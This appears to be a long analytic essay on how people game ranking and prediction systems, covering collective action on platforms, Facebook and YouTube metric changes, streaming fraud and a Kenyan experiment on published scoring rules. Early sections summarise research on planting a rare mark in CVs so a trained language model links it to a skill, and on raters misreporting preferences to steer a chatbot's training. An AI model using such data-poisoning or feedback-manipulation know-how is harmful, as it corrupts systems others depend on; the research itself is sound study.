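A user can steer their own feed but has almost no influence on what a platform learns about people in general. A group may have more influence. Some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts rather than the posts themselves, so that the algorithm doesn't promote the originals. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites several campaigns, including one in 2021 in which Taylor Swift's fans exchanged tips on how to make the old version of an album disappear when she released a new recording.

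*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of how large such a group has to be. Suppose freelancers want a platform's software to credit them with a certain skill. They agree on a mark that hardly anyone uses, such as an unusual character, and add it to their CVs along with the skill. Nearly all the CVs with the mark then list the skill, so the model learns to connect the two when the platform retrains it. It will then usually credit the skill to anyone who adds the mark.

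Let *α* be the group's share of all users and *ξ* the share of other CVs that contain the mark by chance. If the platform learns perfectly from its data, the chance that the mark works is at least

1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

A group of 0.1% of users succeeds at least 90% of the time if it uses a mark that otherwise appears in one CV in 10,000. The group only has to outnumber the other people who use the mark, so a smaller group is enough when the mark is rarer.

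Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten computing skills. Group members needed to alter fewer than 100 CVs for near-perfect success when they could change both the text and the listed skill, and a few hundred when they could change only the text. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the planted connection more reliably. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to such groups.

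The CV trick is pure gaming, because the mark has nothing to do with skill. A group can also use the same theory to make a model ignore something, such as private information it shouldn't use. Whether collective action is a legitimate complaint or cheating depends on what the group is asking for.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied a gentler tactic, in which music fans try to promote a new song by adding it once to each of their own playlists. They took a model released by the streaming service Deezer that suggests songs to continue a playlist, and trained it on a million playlists made by American Spotify users. They ran the experiment offline, so no real listener received the recommendations.

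The song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. Nearly half of the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so the model has very little evidence about what should follow them. If fans put the new song right after the rarest song in each playlist, a single placement can make it the model's first choice to follow that rare song. The table shows the new song's share of recommendations divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed.

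| Where fans put the song | Fans control 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rarest song in each playlist | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |
| At a random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| At the start of every playlist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest of these groups, with about 200 playlists, got the song recommended for nearly 0.5% of other people's playlists. At best, small groups got their song about 40 times as many recommendations as an ordinary song with the same number of placements. Larger groups did better by putting the song just before the most popular songs in their playlists, where there is more competing evidence to overcome but also more recommendations to gain.

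Fans would need to know which songs are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that a group with 1% of playlists could get more than 85% of the full effect using play counts copied from Spotify's website, even though the counts were years newer than the playlists. The side effects were small. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced something the listener would have wanted, and the losses were spread across artists of all levels of popularity.

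These results support the idea that users can make themselves heard without ruining a service for others. But its position in a playlist doesn't make the song better, and the method isn't limited to struggling artists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that a star's fans could use it too, as could one person who controls many playlists. If every artist's fans used it, the rare positions would fill up and the advantage would probably shrink.

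Cen and colleagues describe Uber drivers who began cancelling low-paying rides after learning that the company's algorithm wouldn't penalise them for it. In 2019, drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery service in the United States, went further with a campaign called #DeclineNow. They agreed to turn down any delivery that paid less than a set minimum, so that the company would have to offer more.

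*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign and finds that its success depends on how many drivers are waiting for work. Suppose 100 drivers are available and 60 of them refuse low pay. If 70 orders come in, the other 40 drivers can take only 40 of them, and the company has to raise its offer on the remaining 30. If only 40 orders come in, the other drivers take them all, and the 60 who refused earn nothing. Beyond a certain point, an oversupply of drivers hurts those who take part faster than those who don't. Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants work in shifts, so that fewer are waiting at once.

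The drivers who accept everything also benefit if the campaign raises pay. Trade unions have long faced this free-rider problem, and *Crowding Out the Noise* (2025) lists it among the obstacles to collective action on algorithms. It is less serious for the music fans, who lose almost nothing by adding a song they like.

### When users disagree with each other

The hardest objection to this view is that a better way to be heard doesn't settle what to do when people ask for incompatible things. For example, fans of two singers may want the same place in a playlist, and some drivers would rather take a badly paid order than none.

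Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, tested what happens when two groups try to influence the same system for different purposes. A group that almost always succeeded alone could succeed only about a quarter of the time when another group was active, even if the two did not have opposing aims. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) analyses the same problem in theory and finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how far their aims agree. The high success rates in the CV and playlist experiments, where one group acted alone, are therefore probably close to the best a group could achieve.

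Users of a personalised feed can often want different things without conflict, since the platform can show chess to one and football to another. A shared AI model is less able to accommodate each person separately. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare or rate answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusting the chatbot to score well on the predictions. If raters disagree about how the chatbot should behave, each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences to gain more influence over it.

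Suppose five raters say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5. The rater who wants 8 can report 10 and pull the average up to 5.4. The rater who wants 2 can then report 0 and pull it back to 5. Neither has gained, but if only one of them went back to an honest answer, the average would move further from what that rater wants.

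The developer could instead use the median, the middle answer, which is 5 whether the most cautious rater reports 8 or 10. That rater could change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move the chatbot further from what they want. A method like this, in which nobody can gain by misreporting, is called strategyproof.

The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose two of three raters slightly prefer blunt answers about illness and the third finds them very distressing. The median favours blunt answers, although a gentler chatbot might do more good overall. The developer could ask how strongly each rater feels, but then all three would have reason to claim strong feelings.

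Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that there is an unavoidable trade-off between preventing raters from gaining by lying and training a model that serves everyone well. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can do unlimited damage to a model trained with existing methods, while a fully strategyproof method can perform worse than the ideal by a factor equal to the number of raters. They propose a compromise that fits a separate model to each rater's answers, combines these models with a median, and is cautious where it has little data. Raters then have only a little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best possible as raters and ratings increase, provided that the ratings cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough.

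These results show what raters could do, but not how many of them lie. Someone paid to compare hundreds of answers a day on subjects they don't care about probably has little reason to lie. The risk is greater when a chatbot learns from its own users' ratings, because people with strong views can then organise, as music fans and drivers already do.

The view also fits applicants less well than users. A chess fan and a helpful platform would both gain if the platform knew the truth, so better communication can remove the fan's reason to mislead it. The same is true of a borrower who would repay but whose records look bad. But a borrower who won't repay gains only if the lender doesn't find out, and would use any new way to communicate to mislead the lender.

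## Does changing the measure end gaming or move it?

People who want platforms to reward something better than engagement expect this to reduce gaming, while sceptics expect producers to learn new tricks to suit the new measure. Both may be right, because a change of measure can stop one trick and encourage another. Users then gain only if the new trick harms them less than the old one. Facebook and YouTube have each changed what they reward, while music services have mostly kept their measure and changed their defences.

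### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other, and expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz describe another motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

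Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, a reaction (such as an angry or laughing face) or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A hostile comment counted as much as a kind one. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all of these counted as significant, they were worth as much as 870,000 likes before adjustment.

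The change partly worked by Facebook's own standards. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

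Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned they would. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Articles about self-care and animals did poorly, while divisive posts, junk science and gross pictures did well.

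Political parties adapted too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

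In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist suggested limiting the spread of reshared posts among people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on a part of the ranking that boosted a post if people further down the chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false information, and Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Goodhart had noticed that authorities who set a target also want to meet it, and Facebook's wish to meet its target limited what it would do to repair the damage the target was causing.

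Facebook replied to the report by saying that divisions in society had been growing for decades before the company existed. A spokesperson added, in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, took the sceptics' position that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation, and said Facebook had a team to track down the problems.

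### What the documents can prove

The documents are good evidence of what Facebook rewarded, what its staff reported and which fixes Zuckerberg resisted, but weaker evidence that the ranking made politics nastier. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and a team that has turned negative has a reason to blame the platform. Poland also had European and national elections in 2019, when parties might have attacked each other more anyway. In Spain, a security firm found that insults and threats on political Facebook pages rose by 43%, but its figures begin with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. The parties' complaints are stronger evidence when taken together, because they came from four countries and described the same incentive that Peretti did.

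Comparing platforms can rule out some explanations other than a change in the algorithm. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local American parties between 2016 and 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter. In the first half of 2019, Republican posts got about twice as many shares as Democratic ones, although Democrats posted more often. A change in the national mood should have affected both platforms, unless their users reacted to it differently. The researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the 2018 change was an implausible cause because it had reduced the amount of public content, including posts from parties. But an algorithm can show fewer party posts overall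 and still favour the angriest of those that remain.

On this evidence, passive viewing fell and provocative posts probably increased. Users saw more from people they were close to, but so many thought their feeds had got worse that it is doubtful the change helped them overall.

### Facebook's later changes

Facebook began reducing the reach of political posts and news in 2021. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) follows 40 American news organisations through these changes, using 5.2 million posts and the reactions to them.

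| Period | Average reactions to a news post | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to February 2021 | 2,397 | Presidential election; Facebook starts testing a reduction in political content |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Facebook expands the tests |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Facebook applies the reduction to all users |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | Facebook reduces political content further |
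| June 2023 to March 2024 | 520 | Facebook blocks news in Canada |
| April to December 2024 | 633 | Presidential election |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Facebook ends the reduction |

The organisations posted about as often as before, although reactions fell by 78%. Reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of Walmart and Netflix, rose over the same period, so users had not simply lost interest in Facebook. While the policy lasted, low-quality outlets lost the advantage they had around elections. When it ended, reactions recovered only for low- and medium-quality outlets. Similarly, according to a researcher's conference notes on snurb.info, quality news gained while an earlier penalty on links shared mainly by strong partisans was in force from late 2020, and the old pattern returned when Facebook relaxed it. These quick reversals suggest that Facebook had changed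 what people saw more than what publishers were willing to make.

Publishers can change the style of their posts without changing how many they publish. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the headlines that major American newspapers gave the same article in print and on Facebook. Print readers don't find articles through a feed, so the print headline is a rough guide to what editors would have written without a feed. Shen scored each headline by how closely its phrases matched those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, then compared the three weeks before and after 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had cut political content. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline added about 0.71 points to the gap between the two versions. Afterwards, it added about 0.41. Emotional tone didn't change. The average post got 27% fewer views, but the people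 who saw it were about as likely to engage as before, so readers' tastes probably hadn't changed.

Editors therefore seem to have rewritten political headlines less once doing so brought them fewer readers. But in another of Shen's regressions, the Facebook headlines of the most political stories became more slanted relative to those of other stories, because they now followed print more closely. Using a model of readers, newspapers and the ranking, Shen also estimates that removing the extra weight Facebook gave to slant would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about what editors want. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether editors found another way to attract attention.

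Rewarding better work may have more effect than penalising a whole subject. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook gave more prominence to quality content from news publishers. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) examines how German newspapers responded and reports that each newspaper's posts became less concentrated on particular political viewpoints, by about half a standard deviation. More varied posts plausibly benefit readers, though readers may not be more satisfied with them.

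### YouTube's move to watch time

When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). The viewer would try another video, and YouTube would count each click as a success. On 15 March 2012 the company switched to watch time, and views fell by about 20% in a day. It extended the change to search results that October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Time Watched Now A YouTube Search Ranking Factor* (2012).

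The switch hurt makers of misleading videos, as intended. One, who had quit a job to make them, told YouTube's engineering director, Cristos Goodrow, that they would no longer be able to pay their mortgage. Businessworld reports, based on an interview with Goodrow, that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear.

Producers soon tried new tricks. In a 2012 blog post, YouTube said that some were shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others were lengthening them to collect more minutes. It warned both groups that this might backfire, because YouTube was rewarding videos that led to longer viewing sessions. That advice gave producers a new target, since a video that leaves people wanting the next one also makes a session longer.

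Accounts differ on whether people watched more. YouTube said total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total viewing time had fallen, although the average time per video had grown from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95. If views fell by 20%, those averages would mean total viewing time fell by about 7%. YouTube's watch time later grew by about 50% a year, but the site was expanding anyway, so this growth doesn't show how much the new ranking contributed.

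Minutes watched also don't measure whether viewers were glad they had watched. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube had changed its recommendations again in 2016, this time to favour satisfaction, which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also trying to define a measure called "quality watch time".

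The satisfaction signals had their own weaknesses. One channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos, because the people who watched it mostly agreed with it. Viewers could also sabotage a video with dislikes and bad survey answers. YouTube's video reviewing 2018 got huge numbers of dislikes from people who objected to the company's policies.

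The move to watch time therefore seems to have reduced misleading thumbnails, at least for a while, and encouraged producers to change the length of their videos and perhaps to be more outrageous. Viewers who no longer had to open one wrong video after another were better off. We can't tell from viewing figures whether this benefit outweighed the harm from the outrageous videos that held their attention.

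### A view from the first frame

On 24 August 2026 YouTube began adding to a video's public view count as soon as its first frame plays, even if the video starts automatically because someone rested the cursor on its thumbnail. YouTube (2026) calls its stricter count "engaged views" and says that payments and recommendations will work as before. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* reports that long videos previously needed about 10 to 30 seconds of viewing to gain a view, and that many producers expect the change to reward mass-produced AI videos.

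If neither the ranking nor the payments use the new count, any reward for raising it must come from elsewhere. Sponsors are the most likely source, because they provide much of producers' income and some pay by the thousand views. Suppose a video starts playing a million times, but viewers stay past the first few seconds only 400,000 times. A sponsor that pays $20 per thousand views would have paid $8,000 under the old count and will now pay $20,000, unless it lowers its rate to $8 or pays only for the 400,000 engaged views. Sponsors that do neither will give producers a reason to chase plays that last only a second.

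PPC Land notes that YouTube's help pages still define engaged views of long videos as the same as views. If that definition is current, sponsors of long videos can no longer ask for a stricter count. The same month, YouTube said it would double the viewing a channel needs before it can share advertising income, from 4,000 to 8,000 hours a year, or from 10 million to 20 million views of short videos in 90 days. YouTube is therefore making it harder to qualify for its own payments, even though it has made the view count that impresses outsiders easier to raise. It is too early to tell which behaviour has risen or fallen. Viewers' feeds should have stayed much the same, unless sponsors' money changes what producers make.

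### Paying for music by the play

Music streaming services generally pool a share of their revenue and divide it among artists and songwriters in proportion to how many plays their songs get. Each play often earns less than a cent, but a computer program can play songs all day. In October 2017 Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, calculated that 1,040 fake accounts could each play 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment in the leading fraud case.

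Services and distributors looked for suspicious numbers of plays on single songs, so Smith needed more songs. His own catalogue was too small, and neither borrowing a music publicist's catalogue nor selling fake plays to other musicians gave him enough. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who soon supplied thousands of songs a week. Smith gave them random titles such as "Zygotes" and invented names for the artists. By February 2024, according to one of his emails, his music had collected over 4 billion plays and $12 million. Spread over, say, 400,000 songs and five years, 4 billion plays is five or six a day for each song, about what an obscure song with a few fans might get.

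The fraud was hard to detect in any single song's plays but large in total. In April 2023, Smith's accounts on YouTube Music's family plans played his songs 80.9 million times, according to Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026). Taylor Swift's songs got 9.3 million plays on the same plans. A distributor had accused Smith of fraud in 2018 and a streaming service did in 2019, but he denied it and continued for years.

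In October 2026 a judge sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay back almost $8.1 million. Prosecutors had wanted at least 46 months. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) describes the case as the first federal criminal case of its kind. In Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, Smith's lawyers argue that the harm to each artist was negligible, while an industry alliance says that every fake play diluted the value of every real one. Both claims can be true, because small losses spread over a very large number of artists can add up to $8 million. Such small losses also give each artist little reason to look for the fraud.

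Services have mixed incentives to stop fake plays. When a service pays out a fixed share of its revenue, fake plays change who gets the money but not how much the service pays. Smith's fake accounts also brought in subscription fees. Creative Bloq argues that subscription services still have more reason than YouTube to fight AI slop, because it takes money from the artists who attract subscribers. That argument probably holds for stars who could take their music elsewhere.

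In the summer of 2026 Apple Music introduced a "Made With AI" label, and Spotify said it would label AI-generated artists and stop recommending them. TIDAL went further and stopped paying royalties on AI tracks. TIDAL's rule can hinder schemes like Smith's, which needed more songs than he could get from people, but only if TIDAL can recognise AI tracks. The rule does nothing about fake plays of songs that people made, and it also denies royalties to an AI musician with real listeners.

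Changing how plays turn into money would reduce the reward more directly. If a fake account costs $3 a month, it could earn about $95 a month from the shared pool, based on Smith's figures. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists that subscriber played, the account could earn at most $3. Fraudsters might break into real people's accounts instead, but each would also earn them only a few dollars a month.

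The streaming services' checks made it riskier to concentrate fake plays on a few songs, so Smith spread his across more songs. Real listeners probably noticed little, since the bots mostly played unknown songs, but the musicians those listeners liked earned less.

### Evidence that would settle the question

YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018 changed their rankings for nearly everyone, so it is hard to tell what producers would have done without the change. A platform could instead introduce a new objective in randomly chosen markets first and in the rest a year later. Dividing users at random within a market would give producers too little reason to change. Languages would often make better test markets than countries, because a Polish political party writes mainly for people who read Polish, while a video in English may have viewers in dozens of countries.

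Researchers would need to follow both producers and users. Raters who don't know which ranking was in use could score samples of posts for anger, padding and misleading titles. Researchers could also give users in every market the same satisfaction survey and keep the answers out of the ranking, so that producers had nothing to gain from influencing them.

Suppose 50% of users are satisfied before the change and 58% a month after it. If the new measure really reduces gaming, satisfaction should still be near 58% a year later, or higher if producers have started to make better things. If producers learn to game the new measure, satisfaction should fall back towards 50%, and the ratings of their posts should make it possible to identify which new trick caused the fall.

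Facebook came fairly close to running such a test in 2020, when it reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. It made the change for civic and health posts, and was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Facebook didn't choose those subjects and countries at random, so the comparison would be imperfect. But its records could still help show whether publishers and parties posted less angry content where anger no longer brought them extra reach.

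## Does publishing the rule make gaming worse?

Many technology companies argue that publishing their rules would make decisions worse, because people would know what to fake. Designers of robust rules reply that publication does so much damage mainly because most rules ignore gaming, and that publishing a rule designed to withstand gaming would do much less damage. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this damage in a field experiment in Kenya.

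### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

Some Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. When the experiment was planned, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind, and some borrowers had learned to game the scores. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

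Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that imitated a lender's. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi with smartphones. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of how each person used their phone, such as how many calls they made, and offered a new payment each week. The average payment was about the size of a phone lender's typical loan of $4.80.

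In some weeks the payment was the same whatever people did, so the researchers could record natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so they could attribute any average change to the payment. From these changes they estimated the cost of faking each behaviour, which is the number *c* in the earlier model of phone calls, where a reward of *β* for each action leads to *β/c* extra actions. The table uses their estimates to show how much a typical person would do for one cent per action.

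| Behaviour | Extra actions a week |
|---|---|
| Sending a text | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 18 |
| Making a call | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 0.9 |
| Having a call with someone not in their contacts | 0.5 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 0.2 |

Texts were easy to fake, while calls were harder, especially incoming ones. People could hardly change more complicated measures, such as how much their number of texts varied from day to day. Some of the most informative measures were easy to fake, including the phone's average battery level. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

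The researchers then used these costs in their robust estimator and compared the resulting rules with rules from LASSO, a standard statistical method that selects a few informative measures. Both kinds of rule predicted something about the participant. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner", and others rewarded people for seeming intelligent or having many friends.

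The researchers chose at random who faced which rule and who could see it. When the rule was secret, participants knew only the target and the reward. When it was published, they also saw how much each behaviour would raise or lower their payment, and could try out different amounts on a calculator with sliders.

High earners in Nairobi tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, which is hard to guess. People who had to guess the income rule moved in the wrong direction on average, making about 5 fewer calls than usual and sending about 12 more texts. People who could see the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern held across the other targets. Behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75% of the estimates for published rules and 39% of those for secret ones.

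### How much accuracy publication cost

Each participant's correct payment depended on their true characteristics. For example, someone of above-median intelligence should have received 1,000 shillings, and everyone else nothing. The table shows the typical gap between the correct payment and what the rule paid, with larger gaps weighted more heavily.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published |
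|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the rule raised error by 23% for the standard rule and 11% for the robust one. An operator that switched from a secret standard rule to a published robust one would see error rise by only 9.3%.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues gave the two increases as 23% and 8%, based on three targets. The newer figures cover eight targets and several times as many observations, and the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) repeats the newer prediction errors. Going by the standard errors, the true increase could still be from about 11% to 35% for the standard rule, and from 1% to 18% for the switch to a robust one.

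The robust rule did at least as well as the standard one when both were secret. An operator that wants to keep its rule secret but worries about leaks would therefore lose little by using a robust rule.

An operator can also estimate the cost of publishing a robust rule before publishing anything. Using only the costs of faking, the researchers predicted a 9.8% increase, close to the 9.3% they found. Their predictions for published standard rules were much too pessimistic, at $7.78 of error when the actual figure was $4.64. The method seems better at finding rules that are safe to publish than at predicting how badly other rules will fail.

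### Why the cost could be higher or lower elsewhere

The experiment may exaggerate the benefits of secrecy. The researchers preferred targets for which the standard and robust rules differed, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. They also protected the secret rules better than a lender could. Participants never faced a secret rule for a target after seeing a published rule for it, whereas a lender's applicants can share what they learn for years.

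However, participants had less than a week to respond to each rule, and borrowers with months to respond might find better tricks. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking focus groups for the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussing such methods with participants when they joined.

Many participants had also practised, because the app had already paid them to change some of the behaviours used in the later rules. When Björkegren and colleagues left out anyone who had practised a behaviour used in the rule they faced, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when it was secret and $4.68 when it was published. The robust rule's error was also lower when it was published. The figures are too noisy to show that publication helped, but they suggest the 23% may depend partly on people who had learned how to respond.

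Another difficulty is that phone use predicted some of the targets poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. For intelligence, ignoring the phone data and paying everyone $5 would have given an error of $5.00. The researchers expected the standard rule to have an error of $4.97 even if nobody gamed it. Keeping the rule secret therefore protected very little accuracy in that case, whereas a lender whose data predict repayment well has more accuracy to lose by publishing its rule.

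Participants also had no way to improve, since making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. The experiment therefore can't test the suggestion by Immorlica and colleagues that publishing a ranking would lead producers to make better things. In their model, quality can fall when tricks take more effort.

### Poverty scores and televisions

Governments that can't observe people's incomes often decide who gets benefits by looking at possessions and other visible signs of wealth. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for a score based on such signs. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and families borrowing and lending children.

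This loss is measured in money rather than accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the Kenyan figures, but it suggests that publication can do more damage when the stakes are higher. Who learns the rule may also matter, because an official may be able to use it to help hundreds of households, while a phone user can change only one person's data. Borrowing a child for an interview is fraud, so inspections might have prevented some of the losses without changing the formula or its secrecy.

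People can respond to an unpublished rule. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that after a census in Indonesia asked about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem less wealthy. They could tell from the question that televisions mattered and which answer would make them look poorer, even without knowing how many points a television was worth.

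Secrecy therefore probably protects some measures better than others. In Kenya, participants who didn't know the rule often changed the wrong thing, because few people would guess that sending fewer texts makes them look richer. Hiding the weights helps much less when people can guess the right answer and easily give it.

### How hiding a rule can backfire

A secret rule can make an operator's decisions worse, because people respond to what they think the rule is. Suppose the lender in the earlier example raises its cutoff from 600 to 650 to allow for faking, but doesn't tell anyone. An applicant at 620 thinks they already qualify, does nothing, and gets rejected. The lender loses every good customer between 600 and 650. Nearly all of them would have raised their scores and qualified if it had published the new cutoff.

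Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) ask in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* how much this kind of confusion can harm an operator that assesses applicants one at a time and learns from its mistakes. Applicants in their model know the operator's past rules but not its current one, as when universities publish last year's cutoff scores. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, with more weight on recent ones.

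Let *γ* be how much each rule counts compared with the one that came after it, so that *γ* = 0.9 means 90% as much. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the operator's mistakes by about

1/(1 − *γ*),

which is 10 when *γ* = 0.9. The operator can correct its rule as soon as it makes a mistake, but applicants with long memories go on responding to the old rules. It may have to repeat the new rule many times before they catch up.

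Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the operator to learn from its mistakes. Applicants who know they can't pass have no reason to change their data, so the operator sees their real data. When the rule is hidden, applicants may wrongly guess that they can pass, change their data and still fail. The operator then sees the altered data and doesn't know what it looked like before. If 20 different kinds of applicant can all make themselves look the same, this can multiply the number of mistakes by about 20.

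These are worst cases, and Shao and colleagues assume that some fixed rule would classify every applicant correctly after the applicants respond to it. They also assume that applicants know the past rules exactly. An operator that has never revealed a rule, and whose applicants each apply once, might do much better by keeping its rule secret. If an operator never changes its rule, secrecy makes little difference in this model, because applicants who respond to the past rules are also responding to the current one.

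In practice, people may learn a hidden rule from how an operator enforces it. González-Lira and Mobarak (2019), cited by Björkegren and colleagues, studied a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile and found that stricter enforcement could teach vendors how the checks worked and help them get round the ban.

### When uncertainty discourages gaming

The best theoretical case for secrecy is that people may not want to spend money or effort on a trick that might not work. Suppose a borrower thinks each extra phone call is equally likely to add 2 cents or nothing to their payment. If they care only about the average gain, they will make as many extra calls as if each were certain to add 1 cent. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a borrower who dislikes risk will make fewer, so an operator can reduce gaming by making its rule less clear.

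Keeping a rule secret is likely to deter ordinary applicants from gaming it more than it deters professionals. Someone who needs one loan may be unable to risk wasting a month on phone calls. A fraudster with 30 SIM cards could use what they learn from failed applications in the next attempt. Secrecy might therefore reduce the number of people who game a rule but do little to stop those who take the most money.

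An operator can also publish part of a rule. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work on releasing a list of possible rules that includes the real one, and on telling people what change to their data would have altered the decision. A rejected borrower who learns that one fewer missed payment would have been enough knows what to work on, but not how the lender scores everybody else. But if thousands of borrowers shared their explanations, they could probably work out much of the rule.

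### Legal duties and X's published code

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires operators to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. The White House's nonbinding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* also called for explanations.

The GDPR's phrase doesn't settle how much detail an operator must give. A lender might say that it considers calls and texts without giving the weight of each. That is more than participants with secret rules knew in the Kenya experiment, but less than those with published rules saw, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much harm such an explanation would do. The harm probably depends on what is being measured. A general explanation could do most of the harm of publishing the full rule if it points people to something they can easily fake, such as an answer about a television, but might do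 little if they still can't tell which way to change their behaviour.

X published its ranking code and weights in August 2026, which gave people much more detail than a general explanation would. But the mistaken claim about reports cancelling likes shows that people can misunderstand a complicated rule even after it is published.

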